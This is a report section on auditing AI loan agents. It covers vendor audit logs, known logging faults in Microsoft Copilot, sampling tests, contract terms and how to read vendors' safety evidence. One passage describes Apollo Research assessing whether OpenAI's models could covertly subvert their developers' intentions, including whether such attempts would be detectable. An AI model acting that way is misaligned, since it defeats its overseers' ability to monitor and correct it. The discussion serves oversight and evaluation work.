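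Salesforce's Agentforce is a platform for building business agents, so it is probably closest to what a seller of loan agents offers. According to Salesforce's *Your Agents Are Getting More Capable. Is Your Observability Tooling Keeping Up?*, Agentforce's session tracing captures the user's input, the agent's planning decisions, its actions, what went to and from the model, errors and the final output. Agentforce also has a language model score each session, using a prompt that the customer can edit. The score is that model's judgment of what happened, so an auditor should ask for the traced events instead.

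Salesforce also has an audit data set covering calls to AI models. According to Salesforce's *Close the Agentforce Usage Visibility Gap With the AI Usage Data Model*, an administrator must turn it on, it requires a licence for the company's Data 360 product, and it does not include activity from before it was turned on.

| Product | What the log holds | Main exclusions | Kept for | Price or plan | Export |
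|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Purview | User, time, agent, files touched | Text of prompts and responses | 180 days by default | Included for Microsoft's AI; charge per record for other AI | CSV file |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Enterprise | Conversations, agent runs, connector calls, admin changes | Software built on the developer platform | Up to 30 days | Enterprise or Edu plan | Downloadable log files |
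| OpenAI, developer platform | Admin changes | Requests and responses | No guaranteed period | Open to platform customers | API |
| Anthropic, Claude Enterprise | Activity, chats, files, agent transcripts | Model's reasoning, some cloud sessions | Six years for activity; transcripts vary | Enterprise plan | API |
| Anthropic, developer platform | Admin and resource events | Prompts and responses | Six years | Open to eligible customers | API |
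| Salesforce Agentforce | Inputs, planning decisions, actions, errors, outputs | Audit data from before somebody turned it on | No period given | Tracing included; audit data needs a Data 360 licence | Bulk download and queries |

A company that sells loan agents to banks would probably reach its model through a developer platform. On those platforms, as the table shows, the model company's compliance log would show that somebody created an access key but nothing about the declined applicant. Enkrypt AI, which sells monitoring for such software, makes the same point about OpenAI's logs. The bank therefore needs the agent vendor's own log of each call, even if the vendor's brochure mentions the model company's compliance features.

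Retention is the other obvious problem. Of the periods in the table, only Anthropic's six years exceeds the 25 months that US lenders must keep consumer applications. Even 180 days is slightly shorter than the six months the applicant took to complain.

### Why vendors offer logs and what happens when they charge

Vendors offer logs mostly because large customers won't buy without them. A bank's security staff send a questionnaire before any purchase, and an auditor checking the bank against a security or AI management standard will later ask for evidence of its controls. Insurers may ask too. OpenAI presented its compliance platform as a way to help enterprise customers run their compliance programmes. Customers can rarely tell whether a log is complete, so the pressure on vendors is mainly to have one.

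It is hard to tell how strong demand for better agent logs is, because surveys reporting that most companies want them often come from companies that sell them. These vendors choose the questions and may recruit respondents from their own customers, so their surveys deserve about as much weight as an advertisement.

Vendor evidence can still be accurate. MintMCP, which promotes gateways that log agent activity, warned that Anthropic's audit logs, Compliance API and data exports all left out Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Anthropic later added Cowork sessions, and its *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* says that this "closes a gap". MintMCP was therefore right about the gap, but its warning is now out of date, and it has little reason to correct a page that criticizes a competitor. Buyers should check such claims against the current documentation.

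When a vendor charges separately for logs, customers have to decide what a log is worth before anything has gone wrong. Many will economise, which limits the evidence available later. In the best-known example, Microsoft reserved some of its most useful security logs for customers on its most expensive licences before 2023. In June 2023 the US State Department discovered that intruders were reading its Microsoft email, because it had paid for logs that showed when somebody opened a message. Organisations on cheaper licences could not have found the same evidence. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, a US senator publicly shamed Microsoft over the charges. In July 2023 Microsoft announced that it would give standard customers more of these logs at no extra charge and keep them for 180 days by default instead of 90.

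Salesforce has moved in the same direction. It used to warn customers of Tableau, its analytics product, that collecting, storing and processing the AI audit trail would use paid credits. According to its newer guidance, Tableau customers' audit data stopped using credits in October 2026. Salesforce has also stopped metering session tracing for all Agentforce customers, and it acknowledges that some teams had limited dashboard access to one or two people while tracing was metered.

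The remaining charges tend to fall on the more independent records. A bank pays nothing extra to monitor Microsoft's own agent with Microsoft's log, but it is then relying on Microsoft's account of itself. Using the same log to monitor another company's agent gives the bank something closer to a second record, but it pays for every entry. Microsoft has costs to cover, and the charges may be small, but charging per entry still gives customers a reason to log less. A bank should therefore try to negotiate a fixed price for the entries its rules depend on.

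### Missing file access in Microsoft 365 Copilot

On 4 July 2025 a researcher at Pistachio, a company that sells security training and monitoring, was using Copilot to generate audit entries for a product test. He noticed that Copilot sometimes read a file and reported its contents without the log showing the access. He hadn't been looking for a flaw, and he concluded that it could also happen by chance in ordinary use. He reported it to Microsoft's security response centre the same day.

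By his account, the case then went as follows:

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 July | Microsoft marked the report as one it was trying to reproduce |
| 10 July | The researcher found that Copilot's behaviour had already changed; when he asked why, Microsoft changed the report's status without explaining |
| 2 August | Microsoft told him that it would release a full fix on 17 August and that he could publish from the 18th |
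| 14 August | Microsoft told him on a call that it had no plans to disclose the fault |

Microsoft rated the flaw "important" but didn't give it a CVE number, the public identifier that security teams use to track flaws. It first said this was because customers didn't need to install anything, then explained that it assigned numbers for this kind of fix only when a flaw was "critical". The researcher accepts that Microsoft followed its policy but disagrees with the policy.

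The policy may make sense for flaws that end when the vendor repairs them, but a repair does not restore missing log entries. A hospital that relied on the log to show who had opened patient files still had an unreliable record for the period before the fix, and it had no reason to suspect this unless it happened to read Pistachio's article. Customers needed to be told about the fault because they had no update to install that would have alerted them to it.

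Microsoft's fix and severity rating leave little doubt that the fault was real, although this account is Pistachio's alone and the company has a commercial interest in attention. The scale is less certain. The article says that any organisation using Copilot before 18 August 2025 probably has an incomplete log, but nobody has published a count of the missing entries. Pistachio later found that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the same problem about a year earlier. If so, entries may have been missing long after Microsoft could have known about the problem.

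Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Blocks Graph Access to Non-IPM Folders* also reports that Microsoft repaired missing file data in Copilot's audit records after someone outside the company reported the problem. A joke in the article, that solid audit data is good unless you are the lawyer who may have to produce the files, fairly describes customers' mixed motives. Those motives may be one reason customers don't complain more loudly about thin logs.

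### Missing events in Copilot Studio

A few weeks later, researchers at Datadog, which sells log monitoring, found a different fault in Copilot Studio. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Datadog Security Labs, 2026) reports that four administrative events that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged produced no entry: changing how an agent authenticates its users, changing its detailed logging, sharing the agent, and publishing a new version.

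An investigator would need these entries, even though they record changes to settings rather than actions on a customer's file. If the loan agent started declining people with adequate incomes on a Tuesday, the investigator would first check whether somebody had published a new version on Monday. If the detailed log stopped on Wednesday, the entry for changed logging settings would help show whether someone had turned it off.

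| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 August 2025 | Datadog found the missing events |
| 2 September | It reported them to Microsoft |
| 15 September | Microsoft reproduced the fault |
| 23 September | Microsoft rated it "important" |
| 15 October | Datadog confirmed that all four events now appeared |
| 13 November | Datadog reported that two of the four were missing again |
| 16 December | Microsoft said that another fix was due by 15 January |
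| 16 January 2026 | One of the two events appeared some of the time |
| 2 March | Microsoft said that its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem |

The two unreliable events were the changes to authentication and to detailed logging. These events still appeared only occasionally or not at all when Datadog published its findings on 10 March 2026. Datadog and Microsoft may both have reported accurately, because an intermittent fault can depend on conditions that one side's test doesn't reproduce.

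Datadog had originally reported a fifth event. In November Microsoft replied that the logging was working as intended and updated the documentation to match. The documentation may have been wrong, but a buyer who tests a log against the vendor's list should keep a dated copy of the list, because the vendor can remove a mismatch by changing either the log or the list.

Microsoft responded to both reports and fixed most of the faults the researchers found, so these cases aren't evidence that Microsoft is worse than its competitors. Its products have many users and attract a lot of outside testing. Similar faults in a small vendor's loan agent might go unnoticed for years.

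### Testing the log with known actions

Datadog's method was simple enough for a bank to copy. The researchers created a new agent, made changes that should each have produced a log entry, and compared the log with what they had done. After 30 minutes they found only two kinds of entry for the agent, and they waited 24 hours before concluding that the others were missing. *Control 3.1*, guidance on Copilot logging for financial firms, similarly advises organisations to confirm that the documented Copilot Studio events appear in their own logs before building anything on them.

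For the loan agent, the bank first lists every type of action the agent can take, including those it hopes won't happen. The list includes reading a credit file, sending a letter, a failed income check, a blocked action, an officer's refusal to approve a decline, a handover to another agent and a change of settings. The bank needs to test each type through every route available to users, because logging can differ between routes. Under Anthropic's exclusions, for example, the same coding agent leaves a transcript on a laptop but none in the cloud.

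Bank staff then make the agent perform each action on fictitious applications, and they write down the time, the application number and the result. They should do at least some of this on the live system, because a test system may have different logging settings. The credit bureau and the income service need to agree to the tests beforehand so that the test enquiries don't end up in a real person's file. The vendor should agree to testing in general but shouldn't know which applications are fictitious, because it could then log them with special care.

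The bank waits for the longest delay that the vendor documents, and preferably a day, before comparing its notes with the raw log rather than a dashboard, which may summarise or filter entries. It looks for missing entries, entries it can't explain, and fields with the wrong contents.

A log can be accurate but easy to misread. Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed* gives three examples. An entry for a user viewing a chat means only that an application loaded it, possibly in the background. Work that Anthropic's own systems do on a user's behalf can appear under that user's name. When a retention policy deletes a chat, the feed does not record the deletion. If the loan agent's log worked like this, "officer viewed application" would be poor evidence that the officer had looked at the application. The bank can test for this by leaving an application unopened and checking whether the log records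 a view.

The bank's own export may also cause a missing entry. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* warns that a customer who exports activity up to the present minute can permanently miss events that arrive late, because each later export starts where the previous one stopped. The bank can avoid this by overlapping its exports and removing duplicates. It should therefore search the vendor's copy before reporting a gap, and test its own export along with the vendor's log.

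Known actions test only the cases that somebody thought of, so the bank also needs to reconcile real activity with records that the vendor doesn't write. Each month it can match the agent's log against:

- decline letters in its own loan system
- enquiries held by the credit bureau and the income service
- messages that passed through its mail server
- reads and changes in its customer database

Some mismatches will be harmless, as they were in Dai and colleagues' tests. For example, a log entry with no matching enquiry at the bureau may only mean that the call failed. The buyer will spend part of the first few months working out which mismatches are harmless. Unlike a sample of test actions, reconciliation covers every action of the type being checked. It can't help with an action that leaves no outside record, such as the agent ignoring a warning.

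Both checks need repeating. A bank that tested Copilot Studio in mid-October 2025 would have found all four events working, but by mid-November that result would have been out of date. The full test should be repeated after every change to the model, the agent or the logging software. Between changes, a small automatic daily test would reveal if a whole type of entry had disappeared.

### How many test actions are enough

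Suppose the log loses a share p of all actions at random, and the bank performs n test actions. Each one has a chance of 1 − p of appearing in the log, so the chance that all of them appear is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of seeing at least one gap is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of seeing a gap, the bank needs (1 − p)ⁿ to be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

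For a log that loses 5% of actions, this is 2.996 / 0.0513, or 58.4, so the bank needs 59 test actions. Other cases work the same way:

| Share of actions missing | Test actions for a 95% chance of seeing a gap | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Dividing 3 by the share missing approximates the 95% column. Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. Salesforce's list price is 20 credits per agent action at half a cent per credit, or ten cents per action. At that price, 299 test actions cost about $30 and 2,995 about $300, plus setup time.

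If all 59 actions appear in the log, the bank can conclude that a log losing 5% or more of actions would have passed this test less than one time in twenty. This doesn't show that the log is complete, or even that it is 95% likely to be complete. A log that loses 1% of actions would pass a 59-action test 55% of the time. At a bank that declines 10,000 people a month, such a log could omit a hundred declines a month.

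The larger problem is the assumption that entries go missing at random. In both Microsoft cases, the losses depended on what the user or administrator was doing. Suppose the loan agent has 20 types of action, and the log never records one of them, a handover to another company's agent, which makes up one action in 2,000. The results then depend almost entirely on how the bank chooses its tests:

| Test | Chance of finding the fault |
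|---|---|
| 299 actions in the agent's usual mix | 14% |
| 299 actions, none of them a handover | 0% |
| One handover | 100% |

Testing one well-chosen action is more useful than testing 299 ordinary ones, but no number of tests will reveal missing handovers if handovers aren't on the bank's list of actions to test. The bank should therefore build that list from several sources, such as the agent's tool permissions, the vendor's documentation and a few weeks of outside records, because the vendor's own list may leave out the same actions as its log.

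One test of each action type still isn't enough, because some faults are intermittent, as in Copilot Studio after the fix. If the log drops half the entries of one type, five tests of that type have a 97% chance of revealing the fault. For 20 types, that is 100 actions, a reasonable daily or weekly routine. To have a 95% chance of detecting a 5% loss within any given type, the bank needs 59 tests of each, or 1,180 for all 20. It might run these before buying and after major updates.

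Losses can also cluster in time. If the logging service fails for an hour every Sunday night, a test on Tuesday afternoon will miss it no matter how many actions the test includes. Spreading the tests over different days and hours helps. Reconciliation also helps, because the credit bureau will have a record of Sunday's enquiries.

### What to put in the contract

A test result is worth more if the contract obliges the vendor to do something about it. Three terms matter most for logs.

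The first is raw export to the bank's own storage. The export should include every entry with all its fields, and arrive well before the vendor's copy expires. For logs like OpenAI's, that means exporting at least every 30 days, and preferably every day. The contract should also require the vendor to export long entries in full, so that the bank gets the whole income response and not just its first 10,000 bytes.

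An early copy also protects the bank if the vendor's copy later changes. On 24 September 2026, Anthropic's activity feed stopped including file and document names, even in entries recorded before that date. A customer that exported its entries in August still has the names, but one that relied on Anthropic's copy has to look up each name separately, and can't do so once the file is gone. OpenAI calls its log files immutable, which may well be true, but a bank that downloads them promptly and stores their fingerprints doesn't have to rely on that claim.

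The bank also needs to confirm that each export is complete. Anthropic's interface doesn't return a total count or a checksum, so Anthropic advises customers to record where each export started and ended and how many entries it held. That record shows that the bank collected what the interface offered, but a better contract would have the vendor send a count and a fingerprint with each batch, which would make it harder to deny later that an entry existed.

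The second term should require the vendor to notify every affected customer of a logging fault within a fixed time, such as five working days after confirming it. The notice should include which types of entry were missing, between which dates, and whether anyone can recover them. This duty should apply even if the vendor has already fixed the fault and the customer has nothing to install. Otherwise, the vendor could do what Microsoft did with Copilot and still comply. The same clause can require notice before the vendor stops logging something or removes an event from its documentation.

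Vendors will resist a clause that requires them to notify customers of logging faults. Every customer, and soon every competitor, would learn that the logs were wrong, and claims may follow. A strict clause also gives the vendor a reason not to look too hard for faults. The bank can reduce that problem by reserving the right to run its own tests and by making the penalty for concealing a fault much larger than any penalty for having one.

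The third is retention after termination. Transcripts from Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for the messaging service Slack, have no default retention period, and Anthropic deletes them when the customer disconnects its Slack workspace. Anthropic's documentation advises customers to export what they need first, but the person who closes an account is often not the person who will face the regulator. For the loan agent, the vendor should keep the logs until the bank confirms in writing that it has a complete and readable copy. The ban on deleting logs during a complaint should also continue after the contract ends. These promises offer little protection if the vendor goes bankrupt, which is another reason to export the logs every day.

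A large bank can probably get most of this from a small vendor. A small bank buying from Microsoft or OpenAI will usually have to accept standard terms, though in the EU it can point to the contract rights that DORA requires. Even under standard terms, it can export the logs daily, run its own tests and compare the results with its own systems. These steps don't oblige the vendor to report faults, so the bank should assume that some will go unreported and test more often.

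## Judging the safety evidence a vendor publishes

Before a bank sees any raw logs, the vendor will probably send it an evidence pack containing test results, safety reports, certificates and perhaps a document about the AI model inside the agent. Vendors draw much of this material from their own logs, so gaps in the logs carry over into it. The vendor also chooses which tests to run and which results to include. A bank can check a log by performing known actions and seeing whether the log records them, but it can rarely repeat a vendor's whole testing programme, so it has to decide how far to believe the pack and how to interpret anything missing from it.

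### From test results to safety cases

The simplest safety evidence a vendor can publish is a single test result, such as "across 500 fictitious applications, the agent never sent a decline without an income check". A system card is a longer document in which a developer describes a model or agent, the tests it ran and the risks it found. A safety case connects the evidence to a conclusion. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* defines safety cases as comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, and notes that other safety-critical industries use them.

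For the loan agent, the main claim might be that it never declines anyone without a completed income check. The vendor could support this with two narrower claims. The first is that the software blocks any decline that lacks a response from the income service, and the second is that the agent has no other way to send a decline. Test results would support the first claim, and a list of the agent's permissions would support the second. From the second claim, the bank would know to check for other ways to send a decline, which it wouldn't have known from test results alone. If the bank finds one, the argument fails even though the agent passed all 500 tests.

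OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety cases as one of the company's new processes and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Even a careful safety case produced this way is still first-party evidence. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

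Such documents may contain little information about a loan agent, even one that runs on an OpenAI model. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the safety-case guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and not the model's later use. One guideline recommends storing agent transcripts where nobody can rewrite them, which would help protect the evidence behind a safety case. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* deals with catastrophic and systemic risks under Californian and EU law, which do not include a wrongly declined loan.

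### What a buyer can infer from silence

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses a box of apples to explain why sellers might reveal even bad news. The buyer can see that the box holds up to 100 apples and knows that the seller has counted them. The seller may leave the number off the label but can't lie about it. If the label reads "at least six", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer should conclude that a box with no number on it is empty, so any seller with at least one apple does better by giving the number.

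Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a seller who holds several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but can't misreport them. Let θ be the product's quality, x the seller's data and r(x) the report the seller chooses to make. The proof has three steps:

1. The seller could always reveal x in full, so the chosen report must leave the buyer with at least as good an impression: E[θ | r(x)] ≥ E[θ | x] for every x.
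2. Averaged over everything the data might have shown, both sides equal E[θ], because a buyer who understands the seller's motives isn't wrong on average.
3. If the left side were ever larger, its average would be larger too. The two sides are therefore equal, and the buyer learns everything relevant.

The argument applies only to claims that buyers can easily verify. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer specialist in the world. "Our agent is safe" is like the boast, while the result from 500 applications is closer to the diamond's weight. Where buyers can't verify quality, Grossman suggests a warranty against something they can observe. For example, the vendor could agree to pay the bank for every decline sent without an income check. If the vendor refuses, the bank should ask why, because there might be a fair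 reason, such as fear that the bank will change the settings.

The argument also requires the buyer to know what information the seller has. Milgrom points out that buyers in his model can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", but a bank usually can't.

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why managers withhold information even when releasing it wouldn't reduce the firm's future earnings. In the better-known one, investors aren't sure whether the manager has any information. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) models this idea mathematically. Because investors can't distinguish a manager who knows nothing from one hiding bad news, managers disclose only some of what they know.

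Suppose a safe agent passes a certain test 90% of the time and an unsafe one 20%, and the bank initially thinks the vendor's agent is equally likely to be either. If the bank knows that the vendor ran the test once and the vendor doesn't mention the result, the agent almost certainly failed, and the chance that it is safe drops to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8), or 11%. But if the bank thinks there was only an even chance that the vendor ran the test, the vendor's silence lowers the chance that the agent is safe only to 38%. A vendor whose agent failed therefore benefits when the bank can't tell whether it ran the test.

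With scores instead of passes, vendors hide results below some cut-off. Suppose every score from 0 to 100 is equally likely and the bank pays in proportion to the score it expects. Let q be the chance that a vendor has run the test and x the cut-off as a fraction of 100. A vendor at the cut-off gains nothing by publishing, so x must equal the average score the bank assumes for silent vendors:

x = [ (1 − q)/2 + q·x²/2 ] / [ (1 − q) + q·x ]

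| Chance that a vendor has tested | Vendors hide scores below |
|---|---|
| 10% | 49 |
| 50% | 41 |
| 90% | 24 |
| 100% | 0 |

A buyer can infer more from a vendor's silence about test results as testing becomes more common. In this model, vendors would disclose their results if they only had to state truthfully whether they ran a test. A bank can try this by asking in writing which tests the vendor ran and making the answer a term of the contract.

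### When disclosure rules discourage testing

Requiring vendors to disclose every result they have may change whether they test. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that voluntary disclosure gives sellers too much incentive to investigate, because they can use good news and ignore bad. According to a Harvard Law School summary, owners who must disclose the findings will pay for an investigation only if they expect it to add more to the asset's value than it costs.

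Suppose the bank would pay €100,000 for an agent known to be safe, nothing for one known to be unsafe, and €50,000 for an untested one that is equally likely to be either. A perfectly accurate test costs €10,000. If the vendor must disclose the result, its expected revenue is €50,000 with or without the test, so testing loses it €10,000. If the vendor can hide a failure, and few vendors test, the bank will still pay nearly €50,000 for an agent with no published result. The vendor then has an equal chance of receiving about €100,000 or nearly €50,000. That averages about €65,000 after paying for the test, so the vendor runs it.

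If a vendor had to disclose its test results, it would still test if it could fix the faults it found. In Shavell's model, this is the right incentive, because a test that only shifts money between buyer and seller is wasteful. The conclusion is less convincing for an AI loan agent because some of the benefit of testing goes to loan applicants, who aren't party to the sale.

In Polinsky and Shavell's (2012) analysis of risky products, compulsory disclosure gives buyers more of the information that firms already have, but it also reduces firms' incentive to gather information. Either effect can be larger. Compulsory and voluntary disclosure are equivalent if the firm must pay for all harm regardless of fault, because buyers then don't need to know the risk, but the applicant who lost her loan has no such protection.

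Harsher penalties for withholding information won't necessarily make vendors disclose more. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* models a seller who must pay damages if an investigator discovers that it withheld information. Raising the damages or the chance of detection can make sellers disclose less often, because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for a product whose seller says nothing.

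These models simplify a great deal and none of them is about AI, but they do support the industry group's warning to NTIA about compulsory publication. A bank can instead specify the tests in the contract and require all the results, so that the vendor can't avoid bad results by not testing.

### One pass out of how many attempts

Selection can also make a true claim misleading. Take the same test, with a 90% pass rate for safe agents, 20% for unsafe ones, and even odds beforehand. If the vendor fixed the test in advance, ran it once and passed, the chance that the agent is safe is:

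0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) = 82%

Now suppose the vendor ran the test ten times and reports only that the agent passed at least once. A safe agent is almost certain to manage this, but so is an unsafe one nearly nine times in ten, since 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89. The chance of safety is then:

1 / (1 + 0.89) = 53%

| Attempts | Chance that an unsafe agent passes at least once | Chance of safety after "we passed at least one" |
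|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 82% |
| 2 | 36% | 73% |
| 3 | 49% | 67% |
| 5 | 67% | 60% |
| 10 | 89% | 53% |
| 20 | 99% | 50% |

A bank that doesn't know the number of attempts can't tell which row applies. If it thought one attempt and ten were equally likely, the reported pass would justify 63% confidence, rather than the 82% it would have if it took the claim at face value.

Ten attempts would be excellent evidence if the vendor disclosed them all. Seven passes out of ten would make the agent about 99% likely to be safe, five would make it about 5% likely, and one would put the chance at roughly one in 30 million. If the vendor reports only that the agent passed at least one attempt, a reader can't tell which of these results it got.

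The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If an agent always gave the same result on the same test, repeating the test would give the vendor no other result to select. But vendors usually change something between attempts, such as the agent's instructions, the test questions or the pass mark, and each change is another chance to pass by luck. The version that passed may also differ from the version on sale.

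In one version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few of the seller's results, and the seller shows the best ones. The buyer isn't misled, because they know how many results exist and assume that the hidden ones are no better than the worst one shown. Milgrom suggested that a future model could make the number of results unknown to the buyer, as it is to the bank.

Before testing, the vendor could send a fingerprint of its test plan to the witness that protects the log. The plan would include the agent's version, the cases, the pass mark and the number of runs. The bank would need to see the full list of plans the vendor lodged, because otherwise the vendor could lodge ten and mention only one. A vendor could still run the tests privately first and lodge a plan once it expected to pass. The best protection is for the bank to write some of the cases itself and reveal them only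 after the vendor has committed to a version of the agent.

### Selective scores on a public leaderboard

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents this kind of selection at Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models. Users compare answers from two anonymous models, and a statistical method called Bradley–Terry converts their votes into scores. The method assumes unbiased sampling, but the site let a small group of companies test several versions privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most during the period studied, and Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

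The researchers simulated the effect and found that testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the Arena's scale, a model 100 points ahead should win about 64% of its comparisons. The researchers then entered several private versions of their own models in the live Arena. Even a few versions produced large gains, including when the models were identical or nearly so, which shows that the gain didn't depend on the simulation's assumptions.

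Well-known companies selected which results to publish when the Arena, a respected test, allowed it. The Arena measures which answers people prefer, so this isn't evidence that vendors select safety results in the same way.

A vendor could do the same with the loan agent without intending to mislead anyone. Suppose it tries ten sets of instructions, all of which really handle 80% of cases correctly, and tests each on 100 cases. The best of the ten will score about 86% on average, by luck. With 1,000 cases each, the best will score about 82%. A bank should therefore ask how many sets of instructions the vendor tried and how many cases it tested each on, and expect the agent to do somewhat worse in use than in the winning test.

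### What agent developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records 45 items of information about each of 30 widely used agents. The researchers relied on public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with the developers, and didn't test the agents. A second annotator reviewed every entry. Eight of the items concern safety, evaluation and social impact, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of those 240 entries.

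| Type of agent | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|
| Business agents (13) | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser agents (5) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat agents (12) | 42 of 96 (44%) |

Business agents, the group closest to a bank's loan agent, had the largest gaps in safety information. Of the 30 agents, 25 had no published internal safety results and 23 had no information on third-party testing. Nine had published capability scores, often without safety results. Claude Code was the only agent with information on all eight safety items, while Manus and Moonshot AI's agent had information on one each.

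Most of the agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and system cards usually describe the model. The Index found agent-specific cards for only four: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. One of its case studies counts only two, so the two kinds of card are evidently hard to tell apart. The difference matters to the bank because a sound model can still decline the wrong person if the vendor connects it to the wrong tool.

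If buyers reasoned like those in Grossman's model and could check vendors' claims, almost every vendor would publish something. Few do, and the Index can't show why. Some vendors may not test, some may be hiding poor results, and some may show results privately to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. The researchers marked an item "none found" when they found no public information and "none" only when they could confirm that the item didn't exist. Buyers should make the same distinction. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but developers of only four of the 30 agents made substantive comments.

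University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes disclosure as "dangerously lagging". The figures support "lagging", but they don't measure how dangerous the agents are. They describe disclosure at the end of 2025. The Index also excluded agents built for a single field, so it wouldn't cover a specialised loan agent.

Company-wide rankings cover even less of what the bank needs. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, partly for relatively strong transparency, and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. It ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because OpenAI ran broader tests and worked with outside testers. Public grades may push companies to disclose more, since readers can compare the grades. But a model maker's good grade is not evidence about the small vendor that built an agent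 on its model.

Even published results can be hard to interpret. *Audit Cards* (2025) finds that reports of AI evaluations are incomplete and inconsistent, and attributes this to a lack of standards. It proposes a checklist of what every report should state: who the auditors were, what they examined and how, what access they had, how they protected the process from interference, and who reviewed the work. Without these details, "tested by an outside firm" could mean anything from an afternoon with the public product to months inside the company. For example, Staufer and colleagues found that HubSpot named the firm that tested the security of its Breeze agents but published neither the method nor the results.

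### Whether vendor evidence helps independent monitoring

The best argument for vendor evidence is that much of it exists nowhere else. Only the vendor can say how an agent behaved when staff used it before release, or which faults other customers have reported. Outsiders can also test published claims, as Datadog did with Microsoft's documentation. Staufer and colleagues could not have compiled their index without developers' documents.

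OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also starts from stated claims. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, which it calls subversion. It will examine four claims:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
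- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Stating the claims separately shows how they depend on each other. If the fourth claim is false, a lack of recorded attempts is weak evidence for the third. An outsider would struggle to make that criticism if the only claim were a general assurance that the models were safe.

A vendor's long safety report may lead a bank's purchasing staff or a busy regulator to skip their own tests. The vendor's choice of tests can also influence what outsiders examine. If every document the vendor provides is about cyberattacks and hostile users, people may not think to ask how often the agent invents an income figure.

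Data that a vendor supplies can be badly incomplete even when no intent to deceive has been proven. Through Social Science One, a partnership set up in 2018 to give researchers access to company data, Facebook supplied data on how people viewed and shared links. In September 2021, The New York Times reported that Facebook had apologised to the researchers for a serious error. The data was supposed to cover all US users but left out about half of them, those who hadn't engaged with political pages enough to make their leanings clear. Any study that used it to describe what Americans saw on Facebook therefore covered only the more politically engaged half.

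Facebook called the problem a technical mistake. Researchers had been using the data for well over a year, and small discrepancies were easy to attribute to the random noise Facebook had added to protect users' privacy. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino discovered the problem by comparing the data with a separate report on popular content that Facebook had published that August.

The case supports both sides. Company data misled the researchers, but other company data exposed the mistake, so publishing more helped. But the researchers were lucky that Facebook had published two sets of figures that should have matched. A month earlier, Facebook had disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political ads through volunteers' browsers, citing privacy and pointing to the data it offered researchers itself. That project studied ads, so it might not have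 caught this error, but independent collection can provide a second record that exposes such errors.

Whether a vendor's evidence helps a bank depends mostly on what the bank would have done without it. If the bank would have bought the agent unchecked, even flattering evidence may prompt a useful question. But a bank that planned to run 300 test applications is probably worse off if the evidence persuades it to run none. The bank can guard against this by setting its own testing budget before it reads the evidence, then using the evidence to decide what to test.

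### A checklist for the evidence pack

The bank can send these questions to the vendor and ask for written answers. "We didn't test that" is a better answer than a blank, because a blank could also mean that the agent failed.

| Question | A useful answer | A warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| What did you test? | This loan agent, with its version, tools and instructions | A system card for the underlying model only |
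| When did you fix the test and the pass mark? | Before the first run, with a fingerprint held by a witness | A plan dated after the results |
| How many attempts and versions did you try? | A full list, including failures and abandoned tests | "Passed", or a best score with no count |
| How many cases of each type did you use? | Separate results, including for failed income checks | One average over easy and hard cases |
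| Who decided whether each case passed? | A written rule, with transcripts the bank can read | A score from an AI model that nobody checked |
| Who did the work, who paid, and who could change the report? | Named people and organisations | "Independently validated" |
| What could the testers not examine? | A list of limits on access and time | No limits mentioned |
| Can we repeat some of it? | Sample cases, and permission to add our own | Results that only the vendor can reproduce |
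| What has changed since the test? | A list of changes, with new results after a change of model | Results from an earlier version |
| Which known risks did you not test? | A signed list | No answer |
| Which result will you guarantee? | Payment for each decline sent without an income check | A refusal with no reason |

A large vendor may not answer all eleven questions from a small bank. The most important answers to press for are the version tested and the number of attempts, because without them the bank can't tell whether a good result applies to the agent it is buying or how much of the result was luck. The bank should then pick two or three of the claims that would matter most in a dispute and test them on its own fictitious applications.

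## Choosing who appoints and pays the verifier

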